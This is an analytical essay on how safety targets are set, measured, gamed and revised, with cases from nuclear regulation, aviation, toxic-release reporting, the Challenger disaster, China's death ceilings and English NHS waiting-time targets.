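Risk assessments are useful for making comparisons. They can show that one pump accounts for a third of a plant's risk, or that a second generator would reduce the risk more than a thicker wall. If the same error affects both sides of a comparison, the ranking may be right even when the total is badly wrong. The advisory committee found in 1985 that such assessments had already proved very valuable for setting priorities.

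The total is much harder to trust because it includes only the accidents somebody thought of. In the invented plant, generators and outside power failed together once in 20,000 years. If the engineers overlooked a once-in-1,000-years flood that would knock out both, the true frequency is more than 20 times as high. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. The advisory committee also pointed out in 1987 that the methods mostly covered a plant's design and included little about how well people ran it.

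Operating experience cannot confirm rates this low either. A fleet of 100 reactors that runs for 40 years without core damage has completed 4,000 reactor-years. By the usual statistical standard, that record is compatible with any rate up to about one in 1,300 per reactor-year, more than seven times the guideline. Checking the one-in-a-million figure would take the same fleet many thousands of years.

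Worldwide experience looks worse. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely damaged five reactor cores in roughly 15,000 reactor-years up to 2011, or about one per 3,000 reactor-years. Apostolakis, an engineer who served as an NRC commissioner, considers such averages of little value to regulators because they treat past, present and future reactors as interchangeable. He also argues that risk assessments don't "predict" the future and only organize what people currently know about possible accidents. His objection to averages is reasonable for Chernobyl, whose Soviet design no American regulator would have licensed. But owners can say after any accident that it happened to a different kind of plant, and if regulators always accept this, they will have no experience to check the calculations against.

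The choice of indicator matters as much here as it did for hospitals, because the health objectives count only deaths. The Fukushima accident in 2011 forced more than 100,000 people from their homes and contaminated a large area, but it would barely have shown up in a measure of prompt radiation deaths. NRC staff had raised the problem of contaminated land in 1997, citing Chernobyl, and in 2000 they suggested adding a general statement about the environment. After Fukushima, most of the advisory committee wanted to explore a broader change. In 2013 the commissioners chose to update their cost-benefit guidance and keep the goals unchanged.

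The health objectives have since become optional for a new generation of reactors. In March 2026 the NRC published its response to comments on Part 53, a licensing rule for advanced designs. Applicants must propose a measure of the plant's overall risk and a level to meet, but NRC (2026) describes the 1986 objectives as only "one acceptable approach". One commenter wanted the rule to include the objectives because health should come before efficiency, and another asked for a number for acceptable risk. The agency rejected both requests and said that no single requirement decides whether a plant is safe enough. That decision is defensible given how uncertain the totals are, but it means that two plants could meet the rule by different measures, which will make them harder to compare.

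### Eighty percent fewer fatal crashes

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. One was the explosion of a TWA flight off Long Island in July 1996. A month later, the White House set up a commission under Vice President Al Gore. In February 1997, the commission called for an 80 percent reduction in the fatal accident rate within ten years.

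Robert Matthews, a safety analyst at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, described what followed in detail in AeroSafety World (2007). Manufacturers, airlines, pilots' and controllers' unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) and adopted the White House goal. Each member sent a senior official who could commit the organization to specific actions, something Sweden's first road-death target had lacked.

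CAST started with the three kinds of accident that killed the most people. One was "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually without realizing it is there. A team of specialists wrote out ten well-documented crashes of this kind as sequences of events and asked what might have prevented each thing that went wrong. They came up with 106 possible measures and scored each for how well it would have worked.

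A second team then asked whether each measure was technically possible, affordable and practical in daily operations, whether it could be ready in time, whether it would need a long regulatory process, and whether the public would accept it. Another group did the same for accidents during approach and landing and found 192 possible measures. CAST reduced the combined list of 298 to 13 projects in areas such as crew training, maintenance and cockpit equipment.

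CAST's baseline covered the ten years from 1987 to 1996, so the cluster of crashes that had caused the alarm did not dominate it. CAST left out security-related events, so its figures do not include the four aircraft hijacked on September 11, 2001. This exclusion is reasonable, since CAST's members were working on accidents, but a reader who sees a figure for the safety of air travel may not know about it.

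GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a 2000 report by Congress's auditors, found that the safety work addressed problems behind more than three-quarters of the fatal commercial accidents between 1988 and 1997. The 80 percent goal was very demanding, because even solving those problems completely might only just have met it. The goal for private flying was easier, a reduction of about 20 percent.

### Was it 73 percent or 83?

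By the autumn of 2007, according to Matthews, the risk of a fatal accident had fallen by 73 percent. He conceded that "strictly speaking" the people who had called 80 percent impossible were right. The FAA's *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016) stated that industry and government had cut the fatality risk by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. Both figures could be correct, because the first measures the risk of a fatal accident and the second measures the fatality risk.

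The 73 percent was an estimate of how much risk CAST's projects had removed. Analysts scored each past accident by severity and estimated how much each project would have reduced its risk. They then adjusted for how many airlines had adopted the project. For example, if one accident killed everyone on board and another killed a quarter, their scores would be 1 and 0.25. If a warning device would have prevented the first with 90 percent probability, and half the fleet now carries it, the device has removed 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45 from a total of 1.25, or 36 percent of the risk. The analysts could have reached 73 percent this way even if crashes had become more frequent for an unforeseen reason.

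The 83 percent refers to fatality risk, roughly a passenger's chance of being killed, whereas the White House commission had asked for a lower rate of fatal accidents. An accident that kills one person in a full aircraft counts as much toward the fatal accident rate as one that kills everybody on board, but it adds very little to the fatality risk. If safer seats and cabins help more people survive crashes, the fatality risk can fall while the fatal accident rate stays the same.

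Fatality risk is probably the better indicator for passengers, but officials reported it against a goal that used a different indicator, and they moved the period by a year. That shift can matter because major crashes are so rare that a single one just before or after the deadline could decide the result. An industry that averages one major crash a year will have none in 37 percent of years and two or more in 26 percent.

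Nobody disputes that flying became much safer, so the exact percentage is not very important. How much CAST contributed is less clear. Airlines were also replacing old aircraft and installing better terrain-warning equipment, some of which they would have bought without a national goal, and there was no comparison group. Still, CAST tied each project to a known cause of crashes and tracked whether airlines had adopted it. Its claim to credit is therefore more convincing than that of the hospital networks, which could not show that their advice had changed the national trend.

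### The second aviation goal

CAST's next goal was to halve the fatality risk between 2010 and 2025. Its members had already dealt with the most common causes of past crashes, according to AVweb's *FAA Aims To Cut Commercial Accidents By Half*, so they turned to data from everyday flights and minor incidents, hoping to find new dangers before anyone died.

FlightGlobal described the goal as cutting the chance of being killed from one in 113 million flights to one in 225 million. A later FAA goal, *Aviation Safety*, set a limit of 4.4 deaths per 100 million people on board by September 2025, or about one in 23 million. The second limit is ten times looser, but the digits are nearly the same, so one of the published figures probably has a misplaced decimal point.

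Halving the risk to reach 4.4 implies a baseline of about 8.8, or more than 60 deaths a year at the time, but no passenger died in a crash of a US airline in 2010. The baseline must therefore be an average over several years or an estimate of the underlying risk.

In January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's National Airport, killing 67 people, 64 of them on the jet. US airlines carry about a billion people a year, so the deaths on the jet alone come to about six per 100 million, above the FAA's limit of 4.4 for the year. Without that accident the FAA would have met the limit easily. One crash is too little evidence to judge whether the underlying risk had halved since 2010.

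The collision does raise doubts about the search for early signs of danger. CAST had originally left midair collisions to a team for "remaining risk" because they had caused so few deaths in its historical data. After the accident, federal investigators found 85 especially close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport in records covering just over three years. The people responsible for the airspace had not acted on this evidence.

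### Half the toxic releases, a year early

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The following year, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than a hundred people to hospital. In 1986 Congress passed a law that required factories to report every year how much of each listed chemical they released. The government published each factory's figures in the Toxics Release Inventory.

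This inventory made it possible to set a target with a real baseline. In February 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), through its 33/50 program, asked companies to cut their releases and waste transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. The 1988 total was about 1.5 billion pounds. About 1,300 companies joined, a minority of those the EPA invited. Members could choose their own goals and faced no consequences for missing them.

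By the EPA's count, the total had fallen by 40 percent in 1992 and by 50 percent, the goal, in 1994. Judged by those figures alone, this is one of the clearest successes of any voluntary safety target.

But the baseline was three years old when the program began. Halving releases in seven years takes a steady fall of 9.4 percent a year. At that pace, they would have dropped by 18 percent by the end of 1990, before the EPA had written to any company. Two of the 17 chemicals also damaged the ozone layer, and the government was already phasing them out under an international treaty and a 1990 law, so companies had to stop using them whether or not they had joined the program.

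Economists have disagreed about how much the program added. Companies that joined may have been planning reductions anyway, as may countries that set road-death targets. Khanna and Damon (1999) allowed for this in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, a study of chemical companies, and found that membership reduced releases. In *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?*, Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left out the two ozone-damaging chemicals, weighted the rest by toxicity, and found no reduction in several major industries. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) concluded in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* that the program did not cause the fall in its members' releases. In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) found that the program had an effect and that members could expect fewer inspections.

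The program probably caused some of the fall, but much less than half of it. Publishing the inventory may have done more, since it embarrassed large polluters whether or not they joined the program. This is hard to test because nobody had national figures from before the inventory existed.

The target also had little to do with sudden disasters like Bhopal. It covered mostly routine pollution, such as solvents that evaporate during ordinary work. A factory could have halved its releases while a tank of poisonous gas became more likely to burst. The EPA set its target for everyday emissions because the law passed in response to Bhopal gave the government a good measure of them.

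### Data, remedies and the cost of a miss

The aviation and chemical industries had data they could count. Investigators examine every airline crash closely, so ten reports were enough to produce 106 ideas, and the factories' annual reports gave the EPA a baseline before it chose its percentages. The nuclear regulator had one American accident to learn from and otherwise had to rely on calculation.

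The two industries also had known remedies. Airlines could buy terrain-warning equipment, and factories could switch to other solvents. The FAA wrote in *Increase Aviation Safety* (2021) that it had already addressed most known hazards. This helps explain why the second aviation goal was harder to reach than the first, even though its percentage was smaller. Nuclear engineers also often knew how to make a plant safer. But once an existing plant had what the NRC considered adequate protection, the NRC could order a further change only if the improvement was substantial and justified its cost.

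In all three industries, the companies produced many of the measurements. CAST let members share sensitive data on condition that nobody passed it on without the owner's consent. Airlines might not have shared the data otherwise, but the rule also made it hard for outsiders to check the 73 percent figure. They could still check crashes, which are public. Reactor owners did most of their own risk assessments, which varied in quality, although the NRC could review them. Factories often estimated their releases instead of measuring them, so a company could sometimes report a reduction after changing only how it made the estimate. But anyone could look up the figures and ask why one factory released ten times as much as another.

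Nobody faced a formal penalty for missing any of these goals, but accidents were expensive for some of the companies involved. CAST's analysts estimated that accidents cost US airlines an average of $90 a flight, or about $1 billion a year. They expected the safety projects to cost $540 million over 13 years and to save more than $670 million every year. Electricity companies also risked losing money, because a reactor accident that harms nobody can still destroy a plant worth billions. In the 1990s EPRI set a core-damage goal for new reactors that was ten times stricter than the NRC's, and called it an "investment protection" goal. The NRC praised it but declined to make it a requirement.

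Hospitals in 1999 were in nearly the opposite position, since they could often bill for treating the injuries they had caused. Chemical companies were in between. They lost money on any solvent that evaporated, but people living downwind suffered most of the harm from breathing it.

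## How do targets get redefined, and when is a revision justified?

Institutions can make a missed target look like a success in at least seven ways, but some of these changes can be justified. A revision is easiest to defend when officials announce it before they know the result, base it on new evidence, keep the old figures and get approval from someone whose performance is not at stake.

### One miss, seven successes

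The invented hospital promised to cut its infection deaths from 90 in 2020 to 45 in 2025, but recorded 62. Suppose its records also contain these facts. Intensive care accounted for 30 of the deaths in 2020 and 32 of those in 2025. Infections of all kinds, most of them not fatal, fell from 900 to 440. One ward stayed open in 2025 despite four new infections in a week, although the rule was to close at three. Deaths then fell to 54 in 2026 and 45 in 2027.

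| Form of drift | What the hospital announces | How the same record now looks |
|---|---|---|
| Later date | The deadline is 2027 | 45 deaths, so the hospital met its target |
| New baseline | A recount of 2020 finds 126 deaths to which an infection at least contributed | 62 is less than half of 126 |
| New indicator | The target covers infections, not deaths | 440 is less than half of 900 |
| Narrower scope | Intensive care does not count, because its patients are sicker | Deaths elsewhere halved, from 60 to 30 |
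| Promise reworded as an aspiration | Halving deaths was an ambition | Deaths fell by 31 percent, which is progress |
| Moved threshold | Wards close at five infections | The ward with four broke no rule |
| Silence | The annual report leaves out the target | Nobody compares 62 with 45 |

Every figure in the right-hand column is correct. The new baseline is the most misleading change, because the hospital recounted 2020 by a wider definition but did not recount 2025. The other changes are harder to object to, since intensive care patients are sicker and a count of 900 infections is steadier than a count of 90 deaths. Readers therefore cannot tell from the form of a change whether it is honest, and those who have only the 2025 report may not notice that anything changed.

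### What chance can do to 30 deaths

Small counts give officials more room, because they vary a good deal by chance. If crashes kill an average of 30 people a year in a city, the standard deviation is about 5.5, by the same square-root rule used for the hospital's deaths. Transport Scotland's *Reported Road Casualties Scotland 2013* applied this rule to a five-year average, which it took as the expected number for the middle year.

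If the mayor promises a 10 percent fall in the city's deaths, that is a fall of three deaths, or about half a standard deviation. The city will meet that target, with 27 deaths or fewer, in about one year in three even if the roads stay as dangerous as before. If the mayor does cut the danger by 10 percent, the city will still miss it in nearly half of all years.

StatsChat (2012), a New Zealand statistics blog, gives a quick way to estimate the range of averages that could plausibly have produced a count. The method is to take the square root of the count, add and subtract 1, and square both results. For 30 deaths this gives about 20 and 42. Comparing two years is less certain because both counts vary, so the range is about 1.4 times as wide. The city's deaths would have to fall from 30 to about 16 the next year for the drop to be clearly more than luck. Confirming a 10 percent reduction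 by the same standard would take about 25 years of records before the change and 25 years after it, and the cars and roads would also change over that time.

Actual deaths vary somewhat more than this because one crash can kill several people. Transport Scotland's *The likely range of random year-to-year variation* charts the range that should contain about 95 percent of yearly figures if only chance affected them. About a third of the yearly figures for people killed or seriously injured fell outside that range, which Transport Scotland attributed to real changes as well as chance. When Scotland promised to halve child road deaths by 2020, officials judged the result on a three-year average because the numbers were so small.

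A small fall, such as three fewer deaths, still matters even if nobody can prove what caused it. The UK government's *Testing for statistically significant changes*, a note on fatal accidents, warns against treating small falls as unimportant.

However, anyone who can choose the starting year after seeing the figures can make chance variation look like progress. In a city with an unchanging average of 30 deaths a year, the worst of the past five years will typically have had about 36. An official who measures from that year can present an ordinary year as a 17 percent reduction.

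### The year after the alarm

An alarm that follows a bad year, as at the invented hospital, has much the same effect as deliberately choosing the worst year as the baseline. Suppose the city averages 30 road deaths a year and then records 40, which should happen by chance about once in 20 years. The mayor promises to cut deaths by a fifth, to 32. Even if nothing changes on the roads, the mayor has about a two in three chance of keeping the promise the next year.

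Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. An exceptionally high count is usually partly bad luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next year. Likewise, a city that has just had a record low of 20 deaths will probably see more the next year, and people may wrongly blame the police chief.

Connecticut is the classic example. According to Glass's *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment*, the state's rate of road deaths reached its highest level of the decade in late 1955. On December 23, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their license for 30 days, and for longer after a second offense. *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) reports that the state had 22 fewer deaths in the first half of 1956 than in the same months of 1955, a fall of 15 percent, and that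 Ribicoff announced Connecticut had stopped "the upward surge in highway deaths".

Those figures imply a fall from about 147 deaths to 125. Chance alone would produce a fall that large between two ordinary half-years about one time in ten, and more often after a record high. The crackdown may well have saved lives, but the governor could not tell whether it had from one comparison.

Speeding arrests in Connecticut also fell, from 4,377 to 2,735. Perhaps people were driving more slowly, or perhaps police had become reluctant to arrest drivers who would now lose their licenses.

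### When a safer hospital looks worse

A count that depends on people's willingness to report harm can move in the opposite direction from the harm itself. Suppose a hospital injures 1,000 patients a year and its staff report 14 percent of the injuries, so managers see 140 reports. The managers then make the wards safer and convince staff that nobody will lose a job for reporting. Injuries fall by a fifth, to 800, but staff now report 35 percent of them, so the number of reports doubles to 280.

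At a second hospital, nurses learn that reporting injuries leads to trouble, and the number of reported injuries drops from 140 to 70. The hospital appears to have halved its injuries, but its patients are no safer.

Outside reviewers could tell the two hospitals apart by checking a sample of patients' records each year. They could also look at severity, since better reporting is the likelier explanation if reports of minor injuries double while deaths and lasting injuries decline. Without such evidence, the director of the first hospital still has a good reason to ask for a different indicator, but the request will be hard to distinguish from an excuse.

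### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

A standard can also drift without a deadline. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch them. The original standard was therefore no damage, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how it changed.

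After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody raised this at the review before the next flight. In February 1984 a flight came back with damaged rings in two joints. Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and a laboratory test showed that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted erosion on future flights because of that margin of about 5 percent.

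In January 1985 the shuttle made its coldest launch so far, with the rings at 53°F, and hot gas blew past the first ring in several joints. Thiokol concluded that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable". That June, engineers inspected a booster from an April flight and found a ring that had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. It had never sealed, and the gas had also eroded the second ring.

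Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded with a launch constraint, a formal status for problems serious enough to stop a flight. He then waived it for each of the next six flights. Five days before the Challenger launch, an entry in the tracking system marked the problem as closed, although nobody had solved it. Thiokol had requested the closure. When the commission asked Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, why he had recommended closure while the company was still looking for a solution, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that the entry was an error. Because of the entry, Challenger flew with neither a constraint nor a waiver on record.

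The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying at temperatures below 53°F. Managers saw no clear connection between temperature and O-ring damage, but they had looked only at the earlier flights with damage. O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer. Thiokol's management withdrew the advice over its engineers' objections, and Challenger launched with its O-rings at about 31°F.

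The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, calls this process the *normalization of deviance*. While researching her 1996 book on the accident, she found that the same five steps recurred from launch to launch. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, examined the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and launched. Each safe return then became a precedent, so people judged new damage against what they had accepted last time instead of the original expectation of no damage.

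Vaughan attributes this partly to the reviews, through which managers and engineers gradually came to see erosion as normal. Tight budgets and schedules made compromise on safety seem an ordinary part of engineering. One manager told her that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes, because losing a booster at sea cost money and eroded rings did not. The organization's structure also hid how serious the problem was. Engineers at the lowest level argued all day over thick packets of charts, but at the top review the issue got two pages and ten minutes.

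### One in 100, or one in 100,000?

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers at NASA put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 flights, while management put it at about 1 in 100,000. If management was right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. A safety officer who studied earlier rockets had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought careful selection and inspection of parts might bring a booster's failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

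Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the program, and the 24 successes before it were too few to settle the disagreement between engineers and management over the risk. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or 79 percent. Even at 1 in 25, it was 38 percent. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two orbiters in 135 missions, a rate close to the engineers' figure and far from management's.

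Officials had also claimed a "safety factor of three" for the rings, because the erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test. Feynman compared this to a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

Feynman found a similar drift in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. The FAA treated a crack in a turbine blade as a failure, and certified an engine for only half as long as two test engines had run successfully. NASA began with much the same rule. Later it dropped the factor of two and let blades run for 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest crack. Some people then argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, which meant that no engine had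 ever failed. Feynman conceded that this definition might be safe if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them between flights, but he doubted that anyone knew this.

### A mistake or a choice?

Feynman likened the decisions to fly with eroded rings to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is no reason to feel safe about the next. Vaughan rejected the comparison. Feynman had been shocked to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but Vaughan found them on the charts for other shuttle parts too, because NASA's procedures required engineers to decide whether the risks they could not remove were acceptable. A waiver was a signed document that followed an extra review, so Mulloy was following the rules when he issued one. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had concluded in the earlier analyses that the joint was safe enough to fly. Vaughan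 concluded that people at NASA made a terrible mistake while following their rules.

Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, read Vaughan's draft and objected, "You make us sound like puppets." Allinson (1998) makes a similar complaint in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of her book. He argues that the word "mistake" excuses people who made choices, and that Vaughan's own evidence contradicts it, since she describes top officials purposely weakening the agency's internal safety system. Nobody told the astronauts about the O-rings, and on the night before the launch, managers overruled the engineers who knew the joint best. They asked the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, when someone should have had to prove that it was safe.

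Vaughan's account fits the years before 1986 better than Allinson allows. A theory about bad managers does not explain why engineers with no obvious wish to hide anything accepted more and more damage. Allinson is more convincing about the night before the launch, when the engineers did object and the managers had a real choice. The dispute matters less for preventing drift than for assigning blame, because a rule that lets the same manager waive a constraint six times in a row is weak whether the manager is reckless or conscientious.

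### Tests for an honest revision

NASA's engineers and managers documented most of their decisions about the O-rings, so documenting a revision does not make it honest. The four tests mentioned at the start, at least when applied together, are harder to pass than a documentation requirement.

The timing of a revision is the easiest thing to check. If the invented hospital's director moves the deadline in January 2026, everyone can see that the change came after the 62 deaths. Moving it in October 2025 is hardly better, because by then the staff can predict that the hospital will miss its target. A change in 2022, announced along with the latest death count, would be much more credible.

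New evidence for revising a target has to come from something that could have turned out differently. A safe flight is weak evidence, because a shuttle with a 1 in 100 risk of disaster would usually return safely too. A laboratory test that might have destroyed the seal is much stronger evidence.

Keeping the old series lets outsiders check the effect of a change of method. Suppose the hospital adopts a better laboratory test in 2024 that detects infections doctors used to miss. It counts 66 deaths that year by the old method and 88 by the new one, a third more. It can then raise the 2020 baseline by a third, from 90 to 120, and the target from 45 to 60. The 62 deaths of 2025 become about 83, and the hospital still misses its target. A fair change of method should not by itself turn a miss into a success. US officials likewise recalculated the 2014 baseline for hospital harm along with the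 later figures.

The last test is whether someone other than the party being judged approved the change. Mulloy imposed the launch constraint and waived it himself, and his superiors did not know it existed. The Presidential Commission was surprised that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the launch. Feynman found a better model in the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as serious. He saw no sign there of the gradual loosening of standards he had found in the boosters and engines, although managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests to save money.

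A revision that loosens a standard can do fairly well on these tests. For example, when the US nuclear regulator stopped trying to define a large release, it had calculations showing that the guideline was far stricter than intended, and its advisory committee agreed.

NASA made at least one revision that was clearly justified. In 1980 it classified the booster joint as having a backup, because the second ring was supposed to seal if the first one failed. After high-pressure tests in 1982, managers at Marshall concluded that the second ring might stop working once the booster reached 40 percent of its maximum pressure. That December they reclassified the joint as one in which a single failure could destroy the shuttle. They acted on new evidence before any joint had failed in flight. Marshall was revising the status of its own hardware, but outside approval matters less when a change makes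 the standard harder to meet. However, several documents at Marshall and Thiokol still used the old classification years later.

In March 1983, less than a week before the next flight, NASA headquarters waived the rule that required a backup. The waiver seems to pass two of the tests, because it came before the launch and an official above Marshall signed it, but no new evidence supported it. That official, Michael Weeks, cited a 1980 review, which was older than the tests that had led to the reclassification. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle program, had assumed that the second ring would work most of the time. When the commission's chairman asked whether experience had shown this, Lunney said he did not know of any that had.

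## What happens when missing a target is punished?

Penalties make people try to improve the number they are judged on, but whether they also reduce harm depends largely on who produces the number and who checks it. English hospitals whose managers risked dismissal shortened their longest waits, although some falsified records or neglected patients whom no target covered. Chinese provinces reported suspiciously few death totals just above their official limits. A US fine for hospitals with high rates of harm has had little clear effect. US states avoided a penalty by choosing road-safety targets that allowed deaths to rise.

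Two laws predict some of this. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated the first while analyzing Britain's attempts to control inflation through the money supply. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it". The invented hospital's death certificates, for example, may become less reliable once the director's job depends on the total.

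Donald Campbell, the psychologist who co-wrote the study of Connecticut's speeding crackdown, argued that the more officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and distort the work it is supposed to monitor. This is known as Campbell's law. Neither law predicts how large the distortion will be, or whether the real improvement will outweigh it.

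### China's death ceilings

In 2004 the Chinese government began giving each province "death ceilings", limits on several categories of accidental death. Exceeding a ceiling would make it harder for the province's officials to win promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, compared provinces' reported deaths with their ceilings. They found that in every category, far more totals were just below the ceiling than just above it.

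Better safety alone would not produce that pattern, because officials who make mines and roads safer still cannot choose the exact number of deaths. Suppose a province has a ceiling of 400 deaths and an expected total of 400. By the square-root rule, the standard deviation is 20, so the province has about a 19 percent chance of finishing between 391 and 400 and about the same chance of finishing between 401 and 410. If it becomes safer and the expected total falls to 380, those chances change to about 15 and 9 percent. The higher range becomes less likely, but the probability still declines gradually as the totals rise.

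Fisman and Wang are reasonably cautious in calling the break suggestive of manipulation. Officials who have counted 395 deaths by November might hide the next six, but they might also close the most dangerous mines until January. That would produce the same break in the figures while saving lives, at least for a few weeks.

Fisman and Wang also compared provinces to see whether safety had really improved. Accidental deaths fell further in provinces that gave municipal officials safety incentives too. Fisman and Wang infer that incentives at different levels of government reinforce each other, which makes sense, since a city official is better placed than a provincial governor to inspect a mine. But a city official whose promotion is at stake also has a new reason to hide deaths. The evidence that some provinces manipulated their totals is therefore stronger than the evidence that the ceilings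 saved lives. Hospital or burial records that these officials did not control would be a better test of whether deaths fell.

### Stars and sackings in the English health service

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) offers a better test, because England punished missed targets and the rest of the country mostly did not. From 2001 to 2005, the government published yearly ratings of zero to three stars for English trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other services (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). The ratings covered about 50 kinds of targets but depended most on a few key ones, several of them about waiting times. Managers could lose their jobs over bad results. Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror" and compare it to a mild version of Soviet production planning.

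Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had tax-funded health services similar to England's, but they did not publish ratings to shame poor performers or directly penalize poor results. In March 2003, virtually nobody on an English waiting list had officially waited more than 12 months for a first planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. Reported waits in those three countries had not generally improved since 2000.

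The share of patients who spent more than four hours in English emergency departments also fell, from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming.

The ambulance figures help separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the target. From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Three years later, some still reached only 40 percent. The government then made the target a key part of the star ratings for 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70 percent.

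Inspectors found that some of the improvement was false. If staff record response times honestly, the number of calls should fall gradually with each extra minute. But some services had a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it, much like the break at the Chinese ceilings. Staff in a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times in this way.

Services also had less obvious ways to improve the percentage. Some classed fewer than 10 percent of emergency calls as life-threatening and others more than 50 percent. They also differed on when to start timing a response. Critics alleged that some services had moved ambulances from rural depots to towns, where crews could reach more people within eight minutes, leaving rural patients to wait longer.

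It is hard to estimate how much faster the ambulances really became. Rounding 8½-minute responses down to eight could raise a service from 40 percent to 70 percent only if a very large share of its calls fell within that half-minute or so. But a service could also improve its figure by putting its slower calls in a less urgent category, and nobody systematically checked for that.

A survey of patients provided an independent check on the waiting times that emergency departments reported. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90 percent of patients within four hours, but only 69 percent of surveyed patients said they were seen that quickly. Two years later the official figure was 96 percent and the survey figure was 77 percent. Some patients may have misremembered, but a gap of about 20 points is hard to dismiss. The survey figure still rose by eight points, which suggests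 that waits did improve, but from a worse starting point than the hospitals reported.

Some hospitals tried to meet the four-hour target in ways that did little for patients or harmed them. Some cancelled operations and brought in extra staff during the period when officials measured performance. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances free for other emergencies. Another target required hospitals to move patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours of emergency admission, and some hospitals responded by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

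Some of the waiting lists were false too. The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine trusts had improperly altered theirs, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The Audit Commission, another public auditor, later spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Spot checks will miss some fraud, but fraud would have had to be nearly universal to explain the whole difference between England and Wales. A London School of Economics account of Bevan's research quotes Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the approach worked, and the evidence on the longest waits supports him.

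A hospital can meet a target in a way that harms patients without falsifying any records. In the worst case that Bevan and Hood describe, a hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Checking only the waiting times for new patients might not have revealed the problem, since those figures could all have been correct.

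The star ratings were also a poor guide to the overall quality of medical care. Researchers found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. A trust could earn three stars while one of its departments was dangerously bad. The system succeeded mainly at reducing waits, which are easier to define and measure than the quality of treatment.

### A fine for the worst quarter of hospitals

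The US government punishes hospitals more directly for harm to patients. Since October 2014, Medicare has cut payments by 1 percent to the quarter of hospitals that perform worst on hospital-acquired conditions. According to CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*, each hospital's score is an average of six measures. Five cover types of infection, which hospitals report to the CDC from patients' charts, and the sixth combines several complications recorded in Medicare bills. A penalized hospital that receives $100 million a year from traditional Medicare would lose $1 million.

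The program ranks hospitals against one another rather than against a target level of harm, and it always fines the worst quarter. Out of 100 hospitals, 25 would be fined whether infections halved at every hospital or rose by a tenth. A hospital that improved by 10 percent could even be fined for the first time because others improved by 20 percent.

Ranking hospitals has some advantages. Officials don't have to guess what reduction is possible or find a reliable baseline, and a pandemic that raises infections everywhere does not put every hospital over the limit. Ranking also prevents hospitals from choosing an easy target. But patients cannot tell from the number of fined hospitals whether hospitals in general are becoming safer.

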